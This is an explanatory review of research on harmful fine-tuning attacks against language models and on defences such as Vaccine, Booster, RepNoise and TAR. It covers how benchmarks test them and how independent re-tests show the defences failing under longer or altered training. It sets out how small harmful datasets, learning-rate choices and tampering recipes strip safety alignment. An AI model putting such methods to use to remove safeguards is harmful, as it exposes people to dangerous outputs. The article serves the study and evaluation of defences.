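# Do defences against harmful fine-tuning work beyond the benchmarks they were tested on?

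## Harmful fine-tuning, its defences and the idea of external validity

Fine-tuning trains an existing language model further on a smaller dataset to adapt it to a particular use. A retailer, for example, might fine-tune a general model on its past exchanges with customers. Each training example pairs an input with the answer the model should give. The training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make those answers more probable. If θ stands for the existing weights, the procedure searches for a change Δθ that minimises the sum of −log P(answer | input; θ + Δθ) over all the examples, and no term in this sum refers to safety.

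Many fine-tuning runs leave θ unchanged. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a very common method, freezes the original weights and attaches a small add-on, called an adapter, to some of the model's layers. The adapter adds a product UV to a weight matrix W, so the model computes with W + UV. Training changes only U and V, which are thin matrices with far fewer entries than W. This takes less memory and compute than training all the weights, and it lets a company keep one base model and a separate adapter for each customer.

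Before release, developers usually put a model through safety alignment, which aims, according to *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), to make the model refuse harmful requests while remaining helpful on benign ones. One technique is further fine-tuning on harmful prompts paired with safe answers, typically short refusals. Another, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards the model for answers that people prefer. With either technique, refusal depends on the model's weights, and a customer's later fine-tuning changes those weights or adds to them.

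### The finding of 2023

In late 2023 several research groups showed that fine-tuning can undo safety alignment. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, through the company's paid service, and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights anyone could download. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of prohibited use, and had GPT-4 rate every answer from 1 to 5, with 5 being the most harmful. The percentage of answers rated 5 is a harmful score, meaning the share of answers to harmful test prompts that a judge marks as harmful.

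| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca, general instructions | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, general instructions | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

(The starting figures vary because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation.)

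The run with ten harmful examples on OpenAI's service cost less than $0.20. The two lower rows are more awkward for a provider, because Alpaca and Dolly are widely used collections of ordinary instructions and answers. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model may forget its alignment as it learns something new, or that training for helpfulness may conflict with harmlessness, but they did not decide between the two explanations. Both models have long been superseded, but the problem is still open, and papers such as *Antibody* (2026) continue to propose defences against it.

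An obvious remedy is to filter the training data. Qi and colleagues ran their 100 harmful examples through OpenAI's public moderation tool, which flagged 17% of the instructions and 21% of the answers. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) measured a better filter in their survey of the field, *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*. It missed 7.71% of harmful examples and removed 3.64% of harmless ones. That miss rate is not reassuring, because ten examples were enough in 2023. Filtering also doesn't help when the training data contain no harmful examples to remove.

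### Who runs the training, and what the customer intends

Most of the literature assumes a hosted service. The customer uploads a dataset, the provider trains the model on its own machines, and the customer can use the resulting model but never gets its weights. The provider can therefore change the model before training, alter the training procedure, or repair the model afterwards. It can also control most of the training settings. When Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's service in 2023, they could set only the number of passes over the data.

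Anyone who downloads released weights decides how to fine-tune them and can leave out any protective step, so the developer can rely only on protections built into the weights before release. Good results in a hosted setting, where the provider keeps the learning rate low, are therefore weak evidence that a defence will work on released weights, where the user sets the learning rate.

The second distinction is between deliberate and accidental harm. In their survey, Huang and colleagues describe customers who upload harmful examples on purpose, for instance to make the provider liable for what the model then produces, and customers who unknowingly collected such examples in the course of business. They consider the accidental case more common. The formal description is the same in both cases, with a fraction p of the examples harmful and the remaining 1 − p benign. Safety can suffer even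 when p is zero, as the Alpaca and Dolly rows show. Qi and colleagues imagine a chatbot for high-school students whose makers trusted the base model's alignment and never checked it again.

How a defence should be tested depends on whether the harm is intended. Against an adversary, a defence must hold for the worst dataset anyone could submit. For accidental harm, it should be tested on the kinds of data that honest customers actually upload, such as counselling conversations used to train a support chatbot. Tests on unrepresentative tasks could overstate or understate how well the defence will work for these customers.

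### Three places to put a defence

According to the survey, a defence should keep the fine-tuned model's harmful score low and let the model do the customer's task about as well as it would have done without the defence. Performance on the customer's task is called fine-tuning accuracy. The survey sorts defences by when they act.

Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) found that fine-tuning a model on partly harmful data changes its hidden embeddings, the intermediate numbers that its layers pass to one another. The embeddings of the original safety examples drifted further as the harmful share rose. Their defence, *Vaccine*, prepares the model for this drift during alignment, before fine-tuning. At each step, it computes the disturbance to the embeddings, up to a fixed size ρ, that would most damage the model's safe answers. It then updates the weights so that the model gives the safe answers despite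 the disturbance.

Booster acts at the same stage on a different quantity. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, have the provider minimise

f(w) + λ [h(w) − h(w′)]

where w stands for the weights, f is the loss (the training error) on refusal examples, h is the loss on harmful examples, and w′ is what the weights would become after one simulated step of training on harmful data. The bracket measures how much the model would learn from that step. Keeping it small should make the model slow to learn from real harmful data later, and λ sets how much this counts against ordinary alignment. The provider pays for either method once, whereas defences at the later stages cost extra computation for every customer.

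**During fine-tuning.** The simplest defence mixes refusal examples into the customer's data, but the number of refusals needed grows with the size of the dataset. Lisa instead alternates between training on the provider's safety data and training on the customer's data. It adds a proximal term, a penalty for moving the weights too far, so that neither phase undoes the other.

Safe LoRA and Antidote both change the model's weights after fine-tuning. Safe LoRA takes the difference in weights between the aligned and unaligned versions of the same base model and treats it as showing which directions matter for safety. It then projects the customer's update onto those directions. Antidote looks for the weights that contribute most to harmful answers and sets them to zero.

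Benign data play a small part in these designs. Booster's formula has a term for refusals and a term for harmful examples, but none for the customer's task. If film reviews or support conversations weaken refusals by some route other than teaching harmful answers, the formula gives no particular reason to expect protection. Vaccine relies on ρ being large enough for whatever drift the customer's data cause. Repairs made after fine-tuning could remove something the task needs, and how much they remove presumably depends on the task. The mechanisms alone therefore cannot show whether the defences work on unfamiliar data.

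### Internal, external and construct validity

A test of a defence is an experiment, and social scientists have a developed vocabulary, going back to the psychologist Donald Campbell, for how experiments mislead. By the count in a blog post, The Incidental Economist's *Methods*, Campbell's 1957 paper lists 12 threats to validity, his 1979 book with Thomas Cook lists 33, and the standard modern text, Shadish, Cook and Campbell's *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* (2002), lists 37. Three of the 2002 book's terms matter most here.

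*Internal validity* concerns whether the thing the researcher varied really caused the difference that followed. If a defended model also saw more safety examples than the undefended one, the extra examples might explain its better score. *External validity* concerns whether the causal relationship holds over variation in persons, settings, treatments and measurements. *Construct validity* concerns whether the particulars of a study represent the general things named in its conclusion; for a score, whether it measures what people say it measures. (A fourth, statistical conclusion validity, asks whether the data are enough to show a difference in the first place.)

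External and construct validity are easy to confuse, and at least one methodologist has argued that in this system they are the same. *The Campbellian construct validity* (2024) replies that neither implies the other. Examples from harmful fine-tuning support this. A judge that only looks for the word "sorry" could favour the same defence on every dataset, so the result would generalise but be weak evidence about harm. Conversely, a judge that measures harm perfectly could confirm a benefit that exists only for models trained on film reviews.

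Shadish and colleagues describe most experiments as "highly local" but with "general aspirations". The textbook solution is to sample randomly from the population of interest, but researchers seldom manage this for people and almost never for treatments or settings. Shadish and colleagues argue that, in practice, scientists generalise by judging how similar the new case looks, working out which differences are irrelevant and which limit how far a result generalises, extending results within or beyond the tested range, and explaining why the effect occurs. Going from one-word labels on film reviews to long, sympathetic replies extends a result well beyond the tested range, so it needs either a good explanation or a direct test.

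Recent work has applied the framework to AI. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write that a measurement M supports an inference I only together with assumptions A (M ∧ A → I). A score on a large enough independent sample supports a claim about further cases from the same source, but any wider claim requires researchers to state and defend their assumptions. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, define the effect of a change relative to one way of training a model, and treat external validity as the difference between that effect and the effect under another way of training. They also cite several studies in which predictions from small training runs held only while the mix of training data stayed the same. For trials that measure how AI affects people's performance, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized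 Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends treating a single study as evidence about one configuration, which is equally good advice for model training.

AI researchers often seem to choose test data for convenience. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* and found that 12.3% relied only on readily accessible datasets and another 27.0% relied on them in part. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Of the benchmarks that defined what they measured, 47.8% used a contested definition, and the reviewers give "harmlessness" as an example of a contested term.

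### A notation for reported scores

It helps to write out everything on which a harmful score depends. Let a reported score be

S(D; B, H, p, R, M, Q, J)

| Symbol | Meaning | An example from the literature |
|---|---|---|
| D | defence | Booster |
| B | benign data | SST2, sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative |
| H | harmful data | unsafe answers from BeaverTails, a public dataset |
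| p | harmful share | 10% |
| R | training recipe | a LoRA adapter, with its learning rate and number of steps |
| M | base model | Llama2-7B |
| Q | test prompts | the 330 instructions of Qi and colleagues |
| J | judge | GPT-4, rating answers from 1 to 5 |

Write ∅ for no defence. The benefit of D on benign data B is then

E(B) = S(∅; B, …) − S(D; B, …)

with the other six conditions equal in both terms. A positive E(B) means that the defence lowered the harmful score. Fine-tuning accuracy needs its own comparison, because a defence can achieve a low S by preventing the model from learning anything.

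An unqualified claim that a defence "works" means that E stays positive, and usefully large, across all seven conditions. No one can check that exhaustively, because three values for each of B, H, p, R and M already make 243 training runs per defence, before anyone varies the prompts or the judge. Shadish and colleagues suggest prioritising the contingencies that change the sign of an effect, since these usually matter more than those that change only its size. A defence that removes 20 points of harm on film reviews is still worth having if it removes only 8 on counselling data, but not if it adds harm there, at least for a counselling service.

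Whether defences carry over to counselling data is mainly a question about B, but the other conditions also matter. In Qi and colleagues' experiments on Alpaca, larger learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse (R), and prompts about malware or fraud exposed more of it than prompts in other categories (Q). An early result in the same paper suggests that the benefit of a defence depends on the data. Adding 100 safe examples to the 100 harmful ones cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful score from 91.8% to 23.0%, while adding 1,000 safe examples to Alpaca cut it only from 31.8% to 22.1%. This evidence is weak because the first run made five passes over its data and the second made one.

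The founding papers disagree about whether fine-tuning on benign data alone weakens the alignment of undefended models. Qi and colleagues saw refusals weaken after fine-tuning on either Alpaca or Dolly. The Vaccine paper reports that fine-tuning without harmful examples did not effectively break alignment on any of its three tasks, and in the Booster paper, training on SST2 alone hardly changed the harmful score. The kind of benign data may well be the reason, as labelling a film review is a much less demanding task than following open-ended instructions. But Qi and colleagues retrained all the weights of Meta's own aligned chat model, while the Vaccine team aligned a raw base model themselves and trained it with LoRA. B, R and M all differed, so these results cannot show which of them caused the disagreement.

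## How authors test their own defences

Researchers who propose a defence usually test it themselves, and many of them follow the same procedure. They align a model, fine-tune it on a mixture of ordinary and harmful examples, and report two numbers, a harmful score and a fine-tuning accuracy. They repeat this without the defence and with rival defences, and print the results in one table. *Antibody* describes the steps in detail:

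1. The researchers align a base model by training it on about 5,000 harmful questions paired with refusals.
2. They take harmful questions with harmful answers from BeaverTails, a public collection of more than 300,000 question-and-answer pairs that people labelled under 14 categories of harm. They mix these with ordinary examples of one task. The default mixture has 1,000 examples, 200 of them harmful.
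3. They fine-tune the aligned model on the mixture, making 20 passes at a learning rate of 0.00001, a fiftieth of the rate in step 1.
4. They put 699 further harmful questions to the model. A moderation model released with BeaverTails classifies each answer, and the percentage it flags is the harmful score. A separate test set gives the fine-tuning accuracy.

A defence changes one or more of these steps. Vaccine and Booster alter step 1, Lisa alters step 3, and Safe LoRA repairs the weights between steps 3 and 4. The most common source of harmful data is BeaverTails, which was used for nine of the 27 defences that Huang and colleagues list in their survey.

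### What the ordinary examples look like

*Antibody* draws its ordinary examples from four datasets.

| Dataset | A typical input | The answer | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | A phrase from a film review, such as "a casual intelligence" | One word, positive or negative | Match with the correct label |
| AG News | A short news item, such as a report on two scientists testing a prediction of Einstein's | One of four category names | Match with the correct label |
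| GSM8K | A school maths problem, such as how many hair clips a girl sold over two months | A few lines of arithmetic ending in a number | Match with the correct number |
| AlpacaEval | A general question, such as why cats rub against people's legs | Free text, often a paragraph or more | GPT-4 compares it with a reference answer |

All four consist of a single request and a single answer. Only AlpacaEval calls for open-ended prose, and none resembles a conversation in which someone describes a problem over several turns and gets a sympathetic reply to each.

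Answer length also affects how much harmful training a given share p represents, because p counts examples while the training loss adds up over tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Suppose that 900 film-review examples from SST2 have one-token answers and 100 harmful examples have 50-token answers. The harmful 10% of examples then supply 5,000 of the 5,900 answer tokens, or 85%. If the 900 ordinary examples were instead counselling replies of 100 tokens each, the harmful answers would supply only about 5%. Some training software averages the loss within each example first, which would remove this difference.

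Length may also help some defences to recognise harmful examples. During fine-tuning, *Antibody* gives more weight to examples with a high score

r = log [π(y | x) / π(refusal | x)]

where π(y | x) is the probability that the current model gives the training answer y to the input x. An aligned model should find a refusal more likely than a harmful answer, so harmful examples should score low and teach the model little. But the probability of an answer is a product over its tokens, so a long answer tends to score lower than a one-word label even when it is harmless. On SST2 the ordinary answers are very short and the harmful ones usually are not, and the formula could separate them partly by length. Counselling data would offer no such clue. (The paper's derivation assumes, for simplicity, that the answers in a batch have similar lengths.) *Antibody*'s harmful score was in fact much higher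 on AlpacaEval than on the other tasks, 24.18% against less than 2%, although the AlpacaEval run also made five times as many passes over its data.

### The protocol in 2026

Two other papers follow the protocol closely. *Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) keeps a model's last internal state on a few harmful questions close to what it was before fine-tuning. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) limits the fraction of safety examples on which the model may get noticeably worse, whereas earlier methods limited how much worse it got on average.

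| | *Antibody* | Lu and colleagues | Entesari and Fazlyab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks | SST2, AG News, GSM8K, AlpacaEval | The same four | SST2, AG News, GSM8K |
| Examples per run | 1,000 (AlpacaEval: 700) | 1,000 (AlpacaEval: 700) | 1,000 |
| Main harmful share | 20% | 10% | 50% |
| Harmful test prompts | 699 | 1,000 | 700 |
| Source of harmful data and judge | BeaverTails | BeaverTails | BeaverTails |
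| Models | Llama 2, Qwen 2, Gemma 2 | Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 1.1 | Llama 3.1, Qwen 3.5 |

All the models have between 4 and 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. In the main tests, half of the fine-tuning data is harmful. That is a severe test, but it seems very unlikely that half of a business's customer records would be harmful by accident. Entesari and Fazlyab also tested harmful shares as low as 5%.

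Their results show that the alignment step can itself make a model more harmful. They started from models that the developers had already trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and trained them further on 5,000 BeaverTails pairs labelled safe. By their own measure, this lowered the harmful score of the smaller Qwen model from 43.0% to 35.0%, but raised that of the larger Qwen model from 43.4% to 54.6% and that of Llama 3.1 from 55.3% to 78.6%. They then judged defences by whether the harmful score stayed near that of the aligned model. On Llama 3.1 with SST2, their own defence met that standard with a harmful score of 77.6%, which is lower than the 91.0% without a defence but still too high for the model to be deployed.

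Some authors use a wider range of data. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) limit how much fine-tuning can change the internal directions that they associate with refusal. Besides GSM8K, they fine-tune on MedQA, a set of medical questions, and OpenOrca, a collection of general instructions. None of the three contains harmful examples. Their main safety test, however, fine-tunes models on only ten synthetic harmful examples. After ordinary LoRA training on those examples, Gemma-2-9B complied with 68% to 74% of harmful test prompts, depending on the benchmark. With RefusalGuard it complied with 3% or fewer, but its accuracy on GSM8K was about ten points lower. This is strong evidence about a small, concentrated attack, but the ten-example runs contain no ordinary data, so they cannot show whether the kind of ordinary data matters.

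The survey by Huang and colleagues had already listed more varied datasets. Five of its eight ordinary datasets are open-ended, including one of dialogue summaries and ChatDoctor, a medical dataset that is probably the closest of the eight to counselling. The newer papers in the table above chose mainly from the other three.

### How much a harmful score of 5% establishes

Take a run with 1,000 examples and p = 0.1, so that 900 examples are ordinary and 100 are harmful. After fine-tuning, the judge flags 35 of 699 answers, a harmful score of 5%. The standard error is

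√(0.05 × 0.95 / 699) ≈ 0.0082

and the 95% interval is therefore about 5% plus or minus 1.6 points. If the researchers drew another 699 questions from the same pool and put them to the same model, they should expect a score of roughly this size. A rival defence with a score of 7% would not be clearly worse. Treating the two sets of answers as independent, the difference of 2 points has an interval of plus or minus 2.5. (Comparing the defences prompt by prompt could give a narrower one.)

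The interval doesn't account for variation between training runs. Fine-tuning is partly random, for example in the order of the training examples, so researchers repeat it with different random seeds to see how much the result varies. Entesari and Fazlyab used three seeds. For their smaller Qwen model, fine-tuned on SST2 without a defence, the harmful score averaged 54.6%, with a standard deviation of 4.2 points between seeds. At that score, the standard error from the choice of 700 prompts is only about 1.9 points, so an interval computed from the prompts alone would have been much too narrow.

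The interval also doesn't account for how results would differ on a new task. Increasing the number of prompts from 699 to 70,000 would shrink it to a tenth of its width, but the researchers would still have fine-tuned the model on film reviews or maths problems. They need to test more tasks to learn how much results vary between them, and three or four would be a small sample even if they had been chosen at random.

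AlpacaEval, the task most like conversation, gives the least precise measurements. *Antibody* and Lu and colleagues both test on 105 questions, which are all that remain of the dataset's 805 items after 700 are used for training. With so few questions, a win rate of 60% has a 95% confidence interval of about plus or minus 9 points. *Antibody* also ran AlpacaEval with only one seed, to save on GPT-4 fees.

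### The case for the protocol

The protocol takes little computing time or money. In *Antibody*, aligning Llama 2 without a defence took an hour on one data-centre GPU, and fine-tuning it took about 16 minutes. The full defence took 6.3 hours in all. The BeaverTails judge is free to use, and a few lines of code can check whether answers are right for SST2, AG News and GSM8K. A university group can therefore test several defences, models and seeds. With counselling data, researchers would have to pay for people or a strong model to assess the replies, and then justify the assessment.

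Shared tasks also make defences easier to compare, at least within one paper. Comparisons between papers are much less reliable, as Booster's results show. Averaged over the four tasks, Booster lowered the harmful score from 33.6% to 19.0% in *Antibody*'s tests and from 70.7% to 62.3% in Lu and colleagues' tests. When Entesari and Fazlyab fine-tuned the smaller Qwen model on SST2, the score was 66.5% with Booster and 54.6% with no defence. Booster's benefit E was therefore 14.6 points, 8.4 points and minus 11.9 points respectively, although all three papers used the same datasets. The models, harmful shares and training recipes differed, and any of these could explain the variation. Authors also tend to run a rival's defence with its published settings, as both later papers did, and settings chosen for an older model may suit a new one badly.

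Huang and colleagues wrote their survey partly to defend this line of work. They report that reviewers rejected some papers for good reasons and others because the reviewers misunderstood the setting, and they list questions for authors whose experiments reviewers call unrealistic. In the main text, they base their case on the deliberate and accidental uploads described earlier. They also explain that a provider would not simply align the model again after each customer's fine-tuning run, because this would cost too much and might undo the fine-tuning the customer had paid for.

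These are good arguments for studying harmful fine-tuning, but they give no reason to think that film reviews can stand in for the data customers upload. The survey reports that fine-tuning a model on SST2 film reviews alone changed its harmful score little, and concludes from this that harmful data are more dangerous than benign data. That is very likely true, but the experiment tested only one benign dataset, with one-word answers.

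### Four conditions for a successful defence

A stricter standard predates most of these defences. Rosati and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, set out four conditions that a protected model should meet, with released weights especially in mind.

*Resistance* means that harmful training does not make the model harmful. Strong resistance requires harmfulness to stay at or below the highest level the defender will accept, however many training steps are run. Weak resistance requires only that exceeding this level takes more steps than the attacker can run. The protocol usually tests resistance at one learning rate and one number of passes through the data, whereas Rosati and colleagues recommend varying the learning rate from too low to teach the model anything to high enough to ruin it. *Antibody* partly does this. Its harmful score stayed below 10%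 as the number of passes rose from 10 to 100, but began to climb significantly at a learning rate of 0.0001, ten times the default. Testing a range of settings matters mainly for models whose weights are released.

*Stability* requires the protected model to be about as capable as the unprotected one on harmless tasks before anyone fine-tunes it. Standard capability benchmarks could check this, but the basic protocol doesn't include them. Huang and colleagues also name stability as a goal, but they mean performance on the customer's task, which fine-tuning accuracy measures only for the task used in the experiment.

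*Generalization* means that a defence prepared with one set of harmful examples holds against another. Defences need this because the defender will not have the attacker's examples. Generalization is in-domain if both sets cover the same kind of harm and cross-domain if the kinds differ, as when researchers prepare a defence with toxic text and test it against harmful question answering. The protocol tests in-domain generalization if the researchers keep the two sets separate.

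*Trainability* requires that the protected model can still learn harmless tasks in about the same number of steps. Rosati and colleagues treat this as optional, since a model that nobody can fine-tune is still protected, but it is essential for a company that sells fine-tuning. Rosati and colleagues advise choosing tasks that models do badly without training, so that there is room for a large improvement. SST2 and AG News are no longer hard enough. Before any fine-tuning, the three models in Entesari and Fazlyab's experiments scored between 91.5% and 99.5% on SST2 and between 98% and 100% on AG News. The smaller Qwen model's AG News score fell from 100% to 89% in the alignment step, and undefended fine-tuning on AG News left it at 89%. The starting scores may be inflated, because the test accepts any answer that contains the correct label, and a wordy answer might mention several labels.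 Either way, a high score after fine-tuning doesn't show that the model learned anything from it. GSM8K is more informative, as the same model's accuracy there rose from 28.0% to 63.3%.

A defence that met all four conditions might still fail on counselling data. The resistance condition covers training on harmful data, and the trainability condition covers how well the model learns a harmless task. None of the four requires the model to stay safe after learning that task, or to resist harmful examples equally well whatever harmless data they are mixed with. An evaluation for a counselling service would have to add both requirements.

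### Harmful training and test data from one source

In the three papers that follow the protocol most closely, the harmful fine-tuning examples, the test prompts, the judge and the data used to prepare the defences all come from BeaverTails. Huang and colleagues state that researchers should use different harmful samples for preparing the defence, carrying out the attack and testing the result. According to *Antibody*, several earlier papers, including the Booster paper, used BeaverTails subsets that overlapped. *Antibody* instead uses three separate sets, with 4,972 examples for alignment, 4,986 for the attack and 699 questions for testing. Lu and colleagues also divided BeaverTails into three sets without overlap.

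Separate samples keep memorised questions from affecting a model's score. But the samples still share the same categories of harm and style of question, which probably makes defences look better in two ways. A model fine-tuned on harmful BeaverTails answers should easily answer further BeaverTails questions, which raises the undefended score. A defence prepared with BeaverTails examples has already been trained on the kind of data that the attack will use, which lowers the defended score. Rosati and colleagues suggest checking for this by leaving one category, such as animal abuse, out of the defence's preparation and using it for the attack.

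Asif and Amiri take their training and test data from different sources. They fine-tune on ten synthetic harmful examples and test with prompts from three benchmarks, AdvBench, DirectHarm4 and JailbreakBench. They explain that this shows whether the model's refusal has weakened in general or the model has only memorised the ten examples.

Feng, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *TokenBuncher*, study attackers who use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for harmful answers and so needs no example answers to copy. Two earlier defences, RepNoise and CTRAP, reduced harmful scores by only 2.7% and 10.1% against these attacks, while TokenBuncher reduced them by 52.4%. They also report that TokenBuncher remained effective when the attacker's questions shifted moderately. For a second measure of harm, they adapted an existing benchmark into WMDP-Evil, which tests whether a model has the knowledge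 and reasoning for complex harmful tasks. A score based on BeaverTails questions could easily miss cases where a model has stopped refusing but is still too incompetent to help with such tasks.

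## Independent re-tests and shared test suites

Published defences usually look weaker when outside researchers test them. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 review of models with released weights by Stephen Casper and others. The review found that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful training, but even the best defences last only several hundred steps when a different group tests them.

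Three sets of re-tests help to explain the gap. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) repeated the published tests of two defences with small changes. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) mainly varied how long the harmful training lasted. Hossain and colleagues built a shared test suite, TamperBench, and used it to test 21 models. All three groups assume that the user has the model's weights.

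| | Qi and colleagues | Zloczower and colleagues | Hossain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defences | RepNoise and TAR | Six, including Vaccine and Booster | Five defended models from other groups, and seven defences rebuilt |
| Models | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B | Four, with 7 or 8 billion parameters | 21, with up to 8 billion parameters, and two larger ones |
| What varied | Order of examples, training software, settings, data | Length of training, learning rate | Type of threat, and 40 training recipes for each |
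| Harmful share p | 100%, or 0% in a few runs | 100% | From 0% to 100% |

### Repeating the original tests with small changes

RepNoise pushes a model's internal activity on harmful questions towards random noise, to make harmful answers hard to relearn. TAR, short for Tamper Attack Resistance, simulates fine-tuning attacks while the developer prepares the model, and adjusts the weights so they make little progress. TAR is mainly used to keep a model from regaining knowledge relevant to biological weapons. TAR's developers measured that knowledge with multiple-choice questions, on which guessing scores about 25%.

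Qi and colleagues re-tested RepNoise using the released weights, code, data and settings, but shuffled the training examples, which the original code had presented in a fixed order. They ran the test five times with different random seeds. The published score lay within the range of their results, so the original report was correct. But at two of the three learning rates, the worst of the five runs left the defended model almost as harmful as Llama 2 without a defence.

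The changes were just as large for TAR. In the original paper, two of three training runs failed completely to restore the dangerous knowledge, and the third raised accuracy only to about 45%. Qi and colleagues repeated each run five times, and the highest accuracy for each was above 60%. The model scores about 71% without TAR.

Taking the worst of five runs is the right way to assess the risk from an attacker, who can keep trying. If a single run breaks the defence with probability q, at least one of five does so with probability 1 − (1 − q)⁵, which is 83% when q is only 0.3. An honest customer who trains once and uses the result faces a 30% risk, which is still far too high for a counselling service. An evaluation should report both figures.

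RepNoise's results also depended on the training software. The original tests used a custom program that computed the training error over the questions and padding as well as the answers. When Qi and colleagues switched to a widely used program from the company Hugging Face, the model with RepNoise became as vulnerable as the one without it. They also found that 75.3% of the test questions had appeared in the data used to prepare and attack the model. When they drew new sets with no overlap, RepNoise made no significant difference on these either.

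In one experiment, they fine-tuned the RepNoise model on just 100 harmless examples, and it largely went back to answering harmful questions. This happened with each of two sets, one with answers from an unusually obedient persona and the other with Alpaca examples selected by a method for finding harmless data that damages safety. Few honest customers would upload either set, so the result doesn't show how a typical dataset would affect the model. It does show that a defence can fail without any harmful examples, and that RepNoise had probably hidden the harmful answers rather than removed them. TAR also lost much of its effect after training on data unrelated to weapons.

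The original tests had missed some of TAR's side effects. Before any fine-tuning, the second released version of the TAR model scored 4.8% on GSM8K's school maths problems, against 74.4% without TAR. On MT-Bench, which tests multi-turn conversations, it scored 5.3 out of 10, against 6.8 without TAR. It was also worse at refusing harmful requests in general. On the 330 harmful instructions from the 2023 experiments, the harmful score rose from 4.3% to 18.8%. A developer who tested only for knowledge about biological weapons would have thought this model safer than the original.

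Qi and colleagues also criticise the main table of the TAR paper for averaging results over 28 simulated adversaries. Of these, 20 used the same dataset with different settings, and only two used LoRA, which largely broke the defence even in the original tests. The average can therefore hide the case that matters most. Averages over ordinary tasks have the same weakness. A mean over SST2, AG News and GSM8K gives two thirds of its weight to one-word labelling and none to conversation.

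### Training for longer

Even a carefully run test shows only that a defence holds up for a certain amount of training. Zloczower and colleagues examined 15 defences, 12 of them published since 2025, and argue that all of them are designed for a limited attacker. Vaccine, for instance, is designed for a disturbance of at most ρ, and Booster for a single simulated step. Other defences are meant to ruin the model's general ability if someone trains it on harmful data. These depend on a link between harmful and ordinary behaviour that the developer trained into the weights. Once the weights are public, a user can train past the point the developer prepared for.

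To test this, they applied six defences to four models and trained each defended model on harmful data alone, at three learning rates. Each of the 72 runs made three passes over the data. They measured harm at 21 points during training with StrongREJECT, a judge that rates each answer from 0 to 1 by how useful it would be to someone making the harmful request. At the end of all 72 runs, the defended model was more harmful than at release, by 0.372 on average.

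That criterion is easy to meet, because the smallest rise observed, 0.022, counts as much as the largest, 0.520. Comparing the defended models with an undefended one after the same training is more informative. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one at 0.528, so the benefit E was at most 0.013.

Results on other models were more mixed. VAA, a defence that concentrates on the safety examples a model is most likely to forget, kept the score of a model called Zephyr at or below 0.069. But even before the attack, the defended Zephyr answered only 42.5% of a set of multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 66.4% for the undefended one. On Qwen 3, the attack partly overcame VAA, but the model's accuracy fell from 45.5% to 25.5%, roughly what guessing would achieve. Such a model would be of little use to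 an attacker, or to a customer whose data contained harmful examples by accident.

Zloczower and colleagues ran each combination only once, which is a weakness given how much the random seed mattered for RepNoise and TAR. They also chose the settings of four defences partly by using the same questions they later used to measure ability. Neither problem seems likely to overturn a pattern that held in every run.

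It is less clear how far the finding extends to accidental harm. Each model was trained on 27,000 harmful examples, counting repeats. A customer who made three passes over 10,000 records, 1% of them harmful, would train the model on 300. The early part of each curve understates what such a short run can do, because the learning rate was still rising from zero. The training mixture also contained no ordinary data, and a provider that hosts the training can limit its length. Zloczower and colleagues did not test *Antibody*, whose full version acts during training.

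### Twenty-one models and nine threats

Developers of a defence can't try every training recipe by hand, so Hossain and colleagues automated the search in TamperBench, which covers nine threats. Two represent accidental damage by fine-tuning the model on harmless data, one with LoRA and the other on all the weights. Six use harmful training data in different forms. The last disturbs the model's internal state while it answers, without changing the weights. For each combination of model and threat, the software tried 40 recipes and kept the most harmful result, for a total of 7,560 trials across 21 models.

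Selecting attack recipes only for harm would often produce a broken model. When the researchers did this, full fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, from 59% to 18%. They therefore accepted a recipe only if accuracy fell by no more than 10% of its starting value, for example from 45% to 40.5%. Because this limit is relative to each model's own accuracy before the attack, it doesn't count damage the defence had already done, so readers also need to see the starting accuracy.

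Within that limit, every one of the 21 models reached a StrongREJECT score above 0.74 under at least one threat. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had added a defence. One of these defences, TAR, reduced the worst score by 0.12, but the defended model's MMLU-Pro accuracy was about 18% before any tampering, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Larger models did no better. In a smaller search with one type of harmful training, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 0.93 and the 8-billion version scored 0.83.

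CRL, which trains a model to represent harmful and harmless content differently, shows how much can depend on the threat.

| Average StrongREJECT score | Undefended | With CRL |
|---|---|---|
| After training on harmless data | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| After malicious tampering | 0.85 | 0.85 |

In the first row, CRL removes about a quarter of the harm that remains after harmless training, which is the kind most honest customers do. Judged on the second row alone, CRL would seem useless. Hossain and colleagues looked for the most harmful recipe in the first row too, which an honest customer wouldn't do, so both scores there are probably higher than such a customer would see. The gap between them could be larger or smaller for that customer. The comparison also covers only one base model.

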